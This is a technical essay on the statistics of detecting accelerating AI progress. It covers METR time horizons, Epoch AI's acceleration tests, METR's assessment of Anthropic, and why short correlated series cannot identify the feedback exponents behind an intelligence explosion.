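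That date fits poorly with recent growth. With p = 1.5 and a singularity 28 years after 2019, the formula for T gives a growth rate of about 7% a year in 2019. World output grew at less than half that rate.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that the figures for ancient times are little better than guesses, and that a few separate jumps in growth could produce the same long-run pattern as a smooth acceleration. The objection about data has less force for comparisons across millennia. In one standard series, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in year 1, or 0.037% a year. Comparing that with growth of about 2% in 1970 gives a slope of 1.8. If the true starting figure was 8 million, the slope is 1.9. But errors of this size ruin comparisons between neighbouring centuries, which an analyst would need to tell a smooth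 acceleration from a few jumps.

The departure since the 1960s is harder to dismiss. The world adds slightly fewer people a year now than it did in 1970, although the population has more than doubled, so the slope over that half-century is close to 0. Kremer's model can explain this because it assumes that families have fewer children once incomes are high enough. More output then stops leading to more people, for a reason unrelated to the returns to ideas. Those who expect AI to restart the old pattern argue that output can buy more AI workers even where it no longer leads to more people. That may be right, but it would be a new feedback loop, and the old slope of 2 measured the loop through population.

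### Tests on modern economic series

Modern statistics are far better than ancient ones, and they give much less support for p above 1. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Charles Jones, whose law relates research effort to efficiency, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929. Extended to 1987, the line came very close to actual income in that year. Income had risen roughly sevenfold over the period with no lasting change in its growth rate, so p was about 1.

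In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones compared productivity growth with the number of American scientists and engineers in research, which rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. Some growth models of the time made the growth rate proportional to research effort, so they implied roughly fivefold faster growth, but productivity growth stayed flat or fell. The extra researchers had only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A measured slope reflects input growth as well as returns, so a p of 1 on the recorded path can come from strongly diminishing returns combined with fast-growing inputs.

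William Nordhaus (2021) tested a wider range of published series in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, mostly for the United States since the Second World War. If information technology were about to dominate economic growth, productivity growth should be rising, capital should earn a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Most of the tests were negative, including the one for productivity growth. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that the economy would take roughly a century to reach the singularity.

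Nordhaus's use of several series addresses a weakness of the single regression. Many things can cause a burst of fast growth, but few of them would also change who earns the income and what firms invest in.

### The slope of METR's time horizon

AI capability has a much shorter record. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 (1.29 log points a year) and every 131 days since 2023 (1.93 log points a year). The longer period contains the shorter one, so comparing the two rates directly understates the change. Seven years at 1.29 make a rise of 9.0 log points, and three years at 1.93 account for 5.8 of them. That leaves 3.2 for the four years from 2019 to 2022, or 0.81 a year.

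For two adjacent periods with growth rates g₁ and g₂, the slope between them is

p = 1 + ln(g₂/g₁)/d

where d is half the total rise in the logarithm of the level. Here d is 4.5, and p comes to 1.19.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated data, splits the record a year later. It estimates growth at about tenfold a year now, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The table shows how the slope changes with the periods compared. In the last row, growth falls back to threefold a year throughout 2026.

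| Periods compared | Earlier growth (log points a year) | Later growth (log points a year) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 and 2023–2025 | 0.81 | 1.93 | 1.19 |
| 2019–2023 and 2024–2025 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| 2024 and 2025, at a steady tenfold a year | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| 2024–2025 and 2026, if the slowdown comes | 2.30 | 1.10 | 0.74 |

If the growth rate changed once, around the start of 2024, every window entirely before or after the change has a slope of 1, and only windows that span it have a steeper slope. A feedback process with p = 1.15 would have a slope of 1.15 in every window. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compares a straight line through the logarithms with a line that bends once. The bent line scores better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. That makes a constant growth rate unlikely, but the comparison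 doesn't include a smoothly accelerating curve, so it can't show whether the growth rate changed once or has been rising all along.

METR updated its time-horizon tests in November 2026, adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still on an exponential path. An exponential path has p = 1. Models did worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

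### Epoch AI's test for a break

The most careful public test for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Two of the curves allowed for a break. One could bend at a date estimated from the data, and the other had separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

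A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch AI scored the curves on how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured the errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. It also prepared the data in four ways, because a burst of releases can look like faster progress when every model counts equally.

On three of the four measures, progress sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because models there get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, or because the record has only about a year of data from before reasoning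 models.

For any single measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. If the exponential of the index, or the time horizon itself, grew with a constant p above 1, the fitted series would rise as −ln(t₀ − t)/(p − 1), where t₀ is the date of the singularity. None of the eight curves has that form. The hyperbola climbs much more steeply near its end, so a poor score for it would be only weak evidence against p = 1.2.

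The best score on the index has kept rising since that test. Epoch AI put the pace at about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, a September model. Five points in about two months is 30 points a year. If each index point corresponds to 0.155 log points of time horizon, as Ho and colleagues' relation implies, the slope between the two-year trend and this last step is 1.30. But if no model beats 174 until mid-May 2027, the same five points will have taken eight months, and the slope will be 0.76. When the last interval contains only one release, the analyst's choice of end date can change the answer.

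Anthropic ran into the same problem in the spring. It keeps its own version of the index, built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the company checks for acceleration by splitting the record at an earlier model and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it. For Claude Mythos Preview, splitting at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.9, and splitting one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave 4.3. Opus 4.6 came only two months before Mythos Preview, so the second ratio depends almost entirely on one new score.

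### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn more scores were available, some from models the public had not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only outside study of acceleration with wide access to a leading laboratory's records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

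METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

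Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after it. Adding the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much harder to defend.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when the fit included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration came from Anthropic catching up.

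Converting these ratios into slopes requires a figure for the earlier pace. The next table uses 15.5 index points a year, which Anthropic reported for the period before Opus 4.5, and converts index points to time horizons as before. It assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch AI's, which is only roughly true.

| Analysis of the scores | Later pace divided by earlier pace | Slope on the time-horizon scale |
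|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.15 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 1.20 |

All four slopes necessarily exceed 1, because any ratio above 1 produces a slope above 1. The main estimate is close to the slopes from METR's time horizon, which come from an earlier rise in the growth rate. A steady p of about 1.15 would produce these two rises, about two years apart and with similar slopes, but so would two unrelated improvements that each happened to double the growth rate.

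METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

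Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, they covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to calculate the returns to research. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

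Some limits were unrelated to redaction. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. The benchmarks were increasingly saturated, with the best models approaching perfect scores. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a related threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly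 the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the results as showing that Anthropic had crossed this related threshold. Because the threshold is defined by the speed of progress, a company can cross it whether p is above, equal to or below 1.

### Faster growth from faster inputs

A capability series speeds up when its inputs grow faster, whether or not rising capability caused the faster input growth. Reinforcement learning is a likely example. If a laboratory's total compute grows fourfold in a year while the share it gives to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%, compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. Once the share stops rising, that growth drops to fourfold, even if research works as it did before. *METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of a slowdown on this limit.

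METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out other kinds of compute. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that before the final training run, companies also spend compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, AI would have to multiply labour by 5.3 to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If compute for experiments rises in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough.

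Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%. A rough calculation gives 44%. Labour supplies 55% of the rise in logarithms when both inputs grow by the same factor, and this is multiplied by METR's 80%. But the argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, and a record of its experimental compute would be much better evidence.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The slope between those years is 1.21. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Even if both had grown at steady rates, the total's growth rate would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the sum. A capability frontier behaves similarly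 when a faster-improving company takes the lead from a slower one.

Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd listed four explanations for its high score: chance or catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and more productive researchers. Todd favoured the first two. METR's later data count against chance and training compute, at least as explanations of the whole year. General skills would raise the slope on agentic benchmarks without any feedback into research.

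### A one-off gain that looks like feedback

Even if AI is the cause, its effect may be a one-time boost. In the Jones law with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, research effort that grows by 0.43 log points a year keeps efficiency growing at 0.52. Suppose a new tool multiplies all research effort by 3.2 and never improves. Efficiency growth doubles at once, to 1.03. Researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls to 0.84 after one year and 0.67 after three as it returns toward 0.52.

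The slope between the three years before the tool and the year after it is 1.47. The slope from that year to the next is 0.81. An analyst who ran the test in the first year after the tool would have reported strong evidence for p above 1, even though this example has no continuing feedback.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli builds this distinction into the definition of a software intelligence explosion. The slope of the log growth rate on the log level must stay above zero as efficiency rises without limit, with compute and the number of human researchers held fixed. A temporary rise in the growth rate therefore doesn't qualify. Anthropic's record can't show whether the slope would stay above zero with compute and staff fixed, because both were growing.

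Cotra works out how much help from AI the faster pace would require. Capability comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling overall progress means finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. The easier ideas then run out sooner, so the multiplier on labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about tenfold. In the example above, holding growth at 1.03 would take an extra 0.43 log points of research effort a year, so the multiplier on effort would have to grow by about 54% annually.

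Anthropic's staff have reported much faster growth than that. Todd reports that in February 2026 they estimated, on average, that AI made them 2.5 times as productive, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12 times by the autumn. Over eight months, that is growth of 2.4 log points a year. If staff make up a third of research effort, this adds 0.8 a year to the growth of that effort, almost twice what is needed to hold the pace, so growth should still be rising. The calculation holds if staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, but it overstates growth if they exaggerated more as the tools became more impressive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the true gain was about 1.6 times when staff were reporting 4.

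## What a short series cannot identify

Collecting more readings reduces the uncertainty caused by noise, but it cannot distinguish between two values of a parameter that predict exactly the same readings. A parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Several of the parameters behind p are not identifiable from a record of steady growth.

### Inputs that grow together

Take the model with a separate exponent for each resource, leaving out energy and algorithms for simplicity. In its worked example, METR's time horizon grew by 1.93 log points a year, compute by 0.92 and data by 0.96. If the horizon grows exponentially, its speed also grows at 1.93 a year, so the exponents only have to satisfy

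1.93 = 1.93 p₀ + 0.92 a_C + 0.96 a_D

This is one equation with three unknowns. One solution is p₀ = 1 with both resource exponents equal to 0, which would mean that capability drives its own growth and chips and data add nothing. Another is p₀ = 0, a_C = 1 and a_D = 1.05, which would mean there is no direct feedback. Both fit every reading perfectly, and each new reading only gives the same equation again.

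Real inputs don't grow exactly exponentially, and their small departures from trend carry some information. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if two explanatory series have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of readings for separating their effects is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². If compute and data each vary independently by about 10% around their trends for four years, their correlation is about 0.99, and 16 quarterly readings are equivalent to 0.28 of a reading on uncorrelated inputs.

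Researchers who study manufacturing have long known about this problem. In 1936 T. P. Wright found that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, and many people have since taken such "experience curves" as evidence that firms learn by producing. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the same curve appears whenever cost falls exponentially and cumulative production grows exponentially, whatever the cause. If cost falls by u log points a year and cumulative production grows by v, then one percent more cumulative production goes with u/v percent lower cost, because both change at steady rates over time.

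In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues checked this on 51 products and technologies. The table shows four of them.

| Technology | Years of data | Fall in cost (log points a year) | Growth of cumulative production (log points a year) | First rate divided by second | Exponent fitted to cost and production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
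| Transistors | 38 | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM memory chips | 37 | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar panels | 41 | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

For the first three, the fitted exponent adds almost no information beyond the two growth rates. Wind turbines differ because the growth rate of their cumulative production varied widely from year to year. Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts based on production did only slightly better than forecasts based on the date alone, even though the production-based forecasts used the true future production figures.

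Many estimates of r divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, which is the same calculation as Sahal's. It gives a number even if effort had no influence on efficiency. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites evidence for this concern. One study found that performance kept improving exponentially in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Another, on military products in the Second World War, attributed only about half of the fall in cost to growing experience.

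Cumulative measures make the problem worse, because adding up a series smooths it. Lafond and colleagues derive a formula in which the volatility of a running total is √tanh(g/2) times that of the underlying series, where g is growth per period. AI chip sales have grown by about 0.23 log points a quarter since 2024, so the installed stock should fluctuate a third as much as sales. Sales therefore contain more of the variation that a regression needs.

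### Steady growth gives r but not β

A steady record determines only r, the ratio of λ to β in the Jones law, because doubling both fits the record equally well. This leaves p = 1 + β(r − 1), the exponent when AI does all the research on fixed chips, undetermined. With r = 1.5, a β of 0.2 gives p = 1.1 and a β of 1 gives p = 1.5. If efficiency starts by growing at 1 natural log unit a year, the singularity is ten years away in the first case and two in the second.

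Tadepalli adds that the technology level in a model like this has no natural units. If one analyst's technology index is the square of another's, the first analyst will find a β half as large for the same history. Ratios such as r do not depend on the choice of index when efficiency is measured directly.

A limit on λ recovers some information. Most economists assume that λ is at most 1. Since β = λ/r, this gives

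p ≤ 2 − 1/r.

With r = 1.5, p can't exceed 1.33, which rules out the β of 1 above because it would need λ = 1.5. With Tadepalli's central r of 1.07, p can't exceed 1.065, so if efficiency initially grew at his estimated 0.92 log points a year, a singularity would be at least 17 years away. At the top of his interval, where r is 2.52, the minimum would be under two years.

Chan and colleagues suggest that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. That timing depends on the starting growth rate, g, as well as on r. In the power-law model, the growth rate rises tenfold after 0.9/((p − 1)g) years. With λ at most 1, a tenfold rise within 1.5 years requires g to be at least 1.3 log points a year if r is 1.9, and at least 3.6 if r is 1.2.

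The sign of β is easier to establish. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily and effort has any positive effect, β must be positive. Whitfill and Wu find that when AI labour and compute for experiments replace each other poorly, an explosion requires β to be negative. A steady record with growing effort therefore counts against an explosion in that case, but only if effort really grew. If the number of useful experiments stayed flat, the measured growth in effort would not be real.

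Separating λ from β requires a change in the growth of effort and enough time to observe the response. The gap between efficiency growth and its new steady rate shrinks at a rate of about β g_A a year. At g_A = 1, the adjustment takes roughly five years if β is 0.2 and one year if β is 1. Suppose r is 1.5 and effort growth suddenly doubles. After a year, efficiency growth has risen from 1.00 to 1.20 if β is 0.2, and to 1.76 if β is 1. Both figures lie within Ho and colleagues' 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.8 log points a year for average efficiency growth over a whole decade.

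Two fits by Erdil and colleagues show how much the shape of the record matters. Their data on US productivity had 67 yearly values, from 1948 to 2014, but productivity and research effort had a correlation of 0.974, so by the rule of thumb the 67 values counted as about three. The fit gave a β of 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5 and a λ of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. This λ was not statistically distinguishable from 0, the value at which research effort has no effect. When they kept only the resampled fits with a positive λ, the estimate of r was 0.25 with a standard error of just 0.06.

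In computer chess, research effort rose and fell much more independently of efficiency, and there were about 255 usable readings. The full fit gave a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39, with standard errors below 0.1, and an r of 0.83. A steady-growth formula, which divides the average growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of effort (23%), would have wrongly put r above 1, at 2.4. The fit implies that efficiency had been growing much faster than the growth of effort could sustain and was slowing down.

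### Curvature is faint at first

Even when an analyst wants only the slope of speed on level, without dividing it among causes, a p slightly above 1 is hard to detect. At p = 1.1, the growth rate rises as I^0.1, so it increases by only 26% when capability rises tenfold. If growth starts at 1 log point a year, that tenfold rise takes 2.06 years, about three months less than the 2.30 years on an exponential path with the same starting rate. An exponential drawn through the two end points of the accelerating path is never more than about 7% above that path.

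A similar rise in the growth rate can also come from a path with no singularity, such as Ord's example in which speed equals I log I. As I climbs from 10,000 to 100,000, its growth rate rises by 25%. The power law with p = 1.1, which reaches infinity in finite time, gives 26%. To tell the two apart over this range, an analyst would have to measure the change in the growth rate to within about one percent.

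### How many readings a test needs

Jafari and colleagues provide a formula for the number of independent readings, m, that a slope test requires:

m ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² s² / (δ² τ²)

Here δ is the distance of p from 1, s is the standard deviation of log speed around the fitted line, and τ is the standard deviation of log capability over the window. z₁ and z₂ set the error rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18.

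To detect p = 1.2 with s = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the test needs 6.18 × 0.09/(0.04 × 0.25), or about 56 readings. (Jafari and colleagues define s² as the variance of log speed itself. That would include the variation the line explains, and would raise the answer to about 280. The standard error of a slope depends on the variation left over, so the smaller number is the right one.)

A τ of 0.5 corresponds to readings spread evenly over a 5.7-fold rise in capability. In the next table, s stays at 0.3 and the size of the rise varies.

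| Rise in capability over the window | Readings to detect p = 1.05 | p = 1.1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7-fold | 891 | 223 | 56 |
| 10-fold | 504 | 126 | 32 |
| 100-fold | 126 | 32 | 8 |
| 1,000-fold | 56 | 14 | 4 |

The smallest entries are optimistic, because with so few readings the test needs larger values of z.

If capability grows by 1 log point a year, it rises tenfold in 2.3 years, and getting 32 independent readings in that time requires a new one about every four weeks. Quarterly data fall far short of that, and the series are also short. Epoch AI's January table of chip sales has 14 complete quarters, and only 16 quarters have passed since the release of ChatGPT. Model releases come more often, but successive releases often share training data, methods and even a base model, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between one release and the next is 0.5, about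 three releases provide as much information as one independent reading.

Measuring over a larger total rise helps more than taking readings more often. METR's time horizon rose by 9.0 log points between 2019 and 2025, or about 8,000-fold. Over that range, the formula requires only nine readings to detect p = 1.1, or 33 if the residual spread is 0.6. Quarterly readings over those seven years would give 28, which is enough in the first case and slightly too few in the second. But the formula assumes that one exponent held from GPT-2 to the reasoning models, and a single jump in the growth rate fits the record about as well as a constant exponent does.

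### Errors that enter twice

An analyst usually computes speed from the same capability readings that go on the other axis, so an error in one reading affects both. Suppose capability really grows exponentially at rate g, which means p = 1, and each logarithmic reading has an independent error with standard deviation w. Measured growth over an interval of length h is

g + (e₂ − e₁)/h,

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors at its start and end. If the first reading happens to be too low, the starting level looks too low and the growth that follows looks too fast. Low levels therefore go with fast growth, and the slope comes out too small. The covariance between measured growth and the measured starting level is −w²/h. Dividing by the variance of the measured level, and by g to turn growth into its logarithm, gives approximately

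p̂ ≈ 1 − w² / (g h (τ² + w²)).

If the analyst plots speed against the level at the end of each interval instead, the minus sign becomes a plus.

The bias is about 0.08 when growth is 1 log point a year, readings are half-yearly, errors are 10% and τ = 0.5. The same data give an exponent of 0.92 or 1.08, depending on which end of the interval the level is taken from. Quarterly readings would at least double the bias, because the true change between readings is smaller while the errors stay the same size.

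Using the level halfway up makes the two biases cancel if both readings are equally accurate. If later readings are noisier, which is likely as the tests become too easy for the best models, a small upward bias remains.

Jafari and colleagues warn only of attenuation, the textbook effect in which noise in an explanatory variable shrinks its estimated coefficient towards zero. If τ is the spread of true log compute and w is the spread of its measurement error, attenuation multiplies the coefficient by τ²/(τ² + w²), provided the same error does not also enter the outcome variable. With a true compute exponent of 0.3, τ of 0.5 and w of 0.3, the estimate will average 0.22.

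Measurement error attenuates a coefficient far more when inputs move together, because the coefficient is estimated only from the part of its input that the others don't predict. At a correlation of 0.974 between two inputs, that part is 5% of the variance. Measurement error equal to another 5% halves the coefficient, and the lost half is mostly added to the coefficient of the other input. Power is easier to measure than research compute or data quality, so a regression on all three would tend to attribute progress to power for that reason alone.

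### Trends that match by accident

In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series whose changes are independent random steps, and regressed one series in each pair on the other. Using a standard test at the 5% level, they found a significant relationship about three times in four. Each series wanders slowly, so over a short stretch two of them often seem to move together or in opposite directions.

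One warning sign is a Durbin–Watson statistic lower than R², the share of variation the regression explains. The statistic is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and near 0 when each closely resembles the last. Lafond and colleagues found this sign in about half of their 51 experience curves when they fitted the levels of cost and production. They then fitted yearly changes instead, but acknowledge that this is not a good solution here. Their regression has no intercept, so it attributes the whole trend in cost to experience. With an intercept, the estimate would depend only on fluctuations around the trend, which are small for most products.

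Slope tests for p have a similar problem. The logarithm of speed is the logarithm of the growth rate plus the logarithm of the level, so a plot of log speed against log level includes the level on both axes. For any series that grows at a roughly constant rate, the points lie close to a line with slope 1, and R² is close to 1. A good fit is therefore no evidence for a power law. The informative plot has the logarithm of the growth rate on the vertical axis, where a feedback process with p = 1.1 has a slope of only 0.1.

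If the growth rate drifts as a random walk for reasons unrelated to capability, while capability rises steadily, the regression amounts to fitting a time trend to a random walk. The true spread of the estimated slope is then about √(1.5m) times the usual standard error, where m is the number of quarterly readings. For 14 quarters that factor is 4.6, and a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about a third of the time. Adding readings makes the factor larger.

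Jafari and colleagues use Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between nearby residuals. These work well in a long series if the errors settle back towards zero quickly. In a short series, the fitted line absorbs much of the slow movement in the errors, so the residuals look smaller and less correlated than the errors were.

Suppose 14 quarterly readings have true errors with a correlation of 0.7 from one quarter to the next, and the Newey–West formula uses two lags. By a rough calculation, the residual variance is then about 55% of the true error variance, and the estimated correlation is about 0.35 instead of 0.7. The standard error is about half as large as it should be, so a nominal 5% test for p above 1 would reject roughly one time in five when p is exactly 1.

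### Breaks and the choice of window

A sudden change in the growth rate can mimic feedback. Fitting each side of the break separately addresses this, but precision falls quickly in shorter windows. Halving a window halves both the number of readings and the spread of log capability, so the standard error rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8. A window long enough to detect acceleration is therefore likely to include a break.

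Testing several windows raises the chance of a false alarm. With four separate windows and a 5% test in each, the chance that at least one rejects p ≤ 1 by luck is 19%. Jafari and colleagues divide the record into regimes wherever a test finds a break, and a single regime with an exponent above 1 can be enough for them to claim a singularity if no physical ceiling is binding in it. They correct for multiple comparisons when they test physical ceilings, but describe no such correction for the search across regimes. The break test also uses the same data as the exponent tests, so it tends to put the boundaries where growth happened to change.

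Tadepalli also had to choose a window. He used the growth of the time horizon since 2023 rather than since 2019, for the sensible reason that laboratories have been applying leading AI systems to research since 2023. The longer window would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to 2.3, which is still above the threshold. Readers learn more from seeing both results than from a confidence interval for either, because the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of window.

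### What the remedies assume

An **instrument** is a variable that changes an input but affects progress only through that input. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in computer chess because developers may work harder when progress looks promising, which would distort the estimated effect of their work. They found no candidate with enough data that was clearly more believable than assuming there was no such distortion. They also note that instruments usually make estimates noisier.

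Jafari and colleagues propose instruments only to remove measurement error. They say the instrument must be correlated with the true input and uncorrelated with the error in measuring it. The calendar date meets both conditions, but using it as the instrument for research effort gives an estimate equal to the trend growth of efficiency divided by the trend growth of effort, which is the naive ratio again. They leave out the important condition that the instrument must be connected with progress only through the input.

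They also recommend smoothing with a Kalman filter, which treats each reading as a noisy measurement of a true level whose growth rate changes gradually. This reduces noise if the assumption is right, but it adds no information. Five-quarter averages of a 20-quarter record contain only about four independent readings, so a regression that treats every average as independent will give standard errors that are far too small. Smoothing also spreads a sudden jump over the surrounding quarters, which makes it look like gradual acceleration. Finally, the filter assumes that the growth rate drifts independently of the level, which rules out the feedback that the next step is supposed to measure.

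Pooling laboratories gives more observations, as in Whitfill and Wu's panel of four, but it assumes that they all have the same exponents and that their errors are mostly independent. Leading laboratories buy the same chips, hire from one another and copy the same ideas, so a discovery such as reasoning models improves all their models at about the same time. If the errors of four laboratories have a correlation of 0.6 in each period, they provide as much information as 1.4 independent laboratories. Pooling helps most when the laboratories' inputs changed at different times.

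Where the data are insufficient, estimates depend on the prior distributions. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues used very wide priors, with a 90% range for r of 0.03 to 37.5. Their single observation narrowed this range to 0.82 to 2.42, so the upper end was about three times the lower. For β, the range was still 0.22 to 4.05, with the upper end about 18 times the lower.

The improvement for r is real only if the Jones law is the right model, and one observation can't test that. The priors can also shift the estimate. For linear programming, a type of mathematical optimisation, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.51, but the median after the update is 1.08. Erdil and colleagues explain that their prior sets an expected pace of progress, and that the update partly attributes much slower progress to diminishing returns.

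A prior spread over a range of values of p also gives zero probability to p being exactly 1, so every path is either slower than exponential or headed for a singularity. Ord objects that the assumption of a power law then mostly determines the result.

The table lists the main quantities and the data that each would require.

| Quantity | Identifiable from steady growth? | Data required |
|---|---|---|
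| Returns to research, r | Yes, if efficiency would not keep growing without growth in effort | Long averages of efficiency growth and effort growth |
| λ and β separately | No | Effort whose growth changes, followed for several years |
| p with AI doing all research on fixed chips | Only which side of 1, and a maximum of 2 − 1/r if λ is at most 1 | The same as for λ and β |
| Resource exponents a_C, a_D and a_E | No, only a weighted sum that also includes p₀ | Inputs that speed up and slow down at different times |
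| Slope of speed on level, on one stated scale | Yes, but it is 1 by definition when growth is steady | For p near 1.1, a rise of 100-fold or more without a break |
| Share of the slope due to feedback | No | Changes in AI's role in research that did not result from progress itself |
| Whether the path has a singularity | No | Levels of capability that nobody has reached |

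## Data and experiments that would separate the causes

An analyst can't estimate the exponents separately from a record in which every input follows a steady trend. Separating them requires one input to leave its trend while the others stay on theirs, for a reason unrelated to how well the research is going. Four study designs can provide such a change, and they measure different things. In the table, an input's weight is the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input.

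| Design | What varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining old and new algorithms | Algorithm, data and training compute, separately | Growth of efficiency, A, and its dependence on scale |
| Random research budgets | Compute or staff of individual teams | λ times the input's weight |
| Outside shocks | Research compute of the laboratories affected | λ times compute's weight, for whole laboratories |
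| Comparing laboratories over years | Growth rates of compute or staff | r times the input's weight |

### Training old and new algorithms at several scales

A researcher can train models with methods from different years, using each method at a range of compute budgets, and record the loss. The results show how much of the efficiency gain depends on scale, and so would stop if compute budgets stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain depended on scale, but they tested only very small models.

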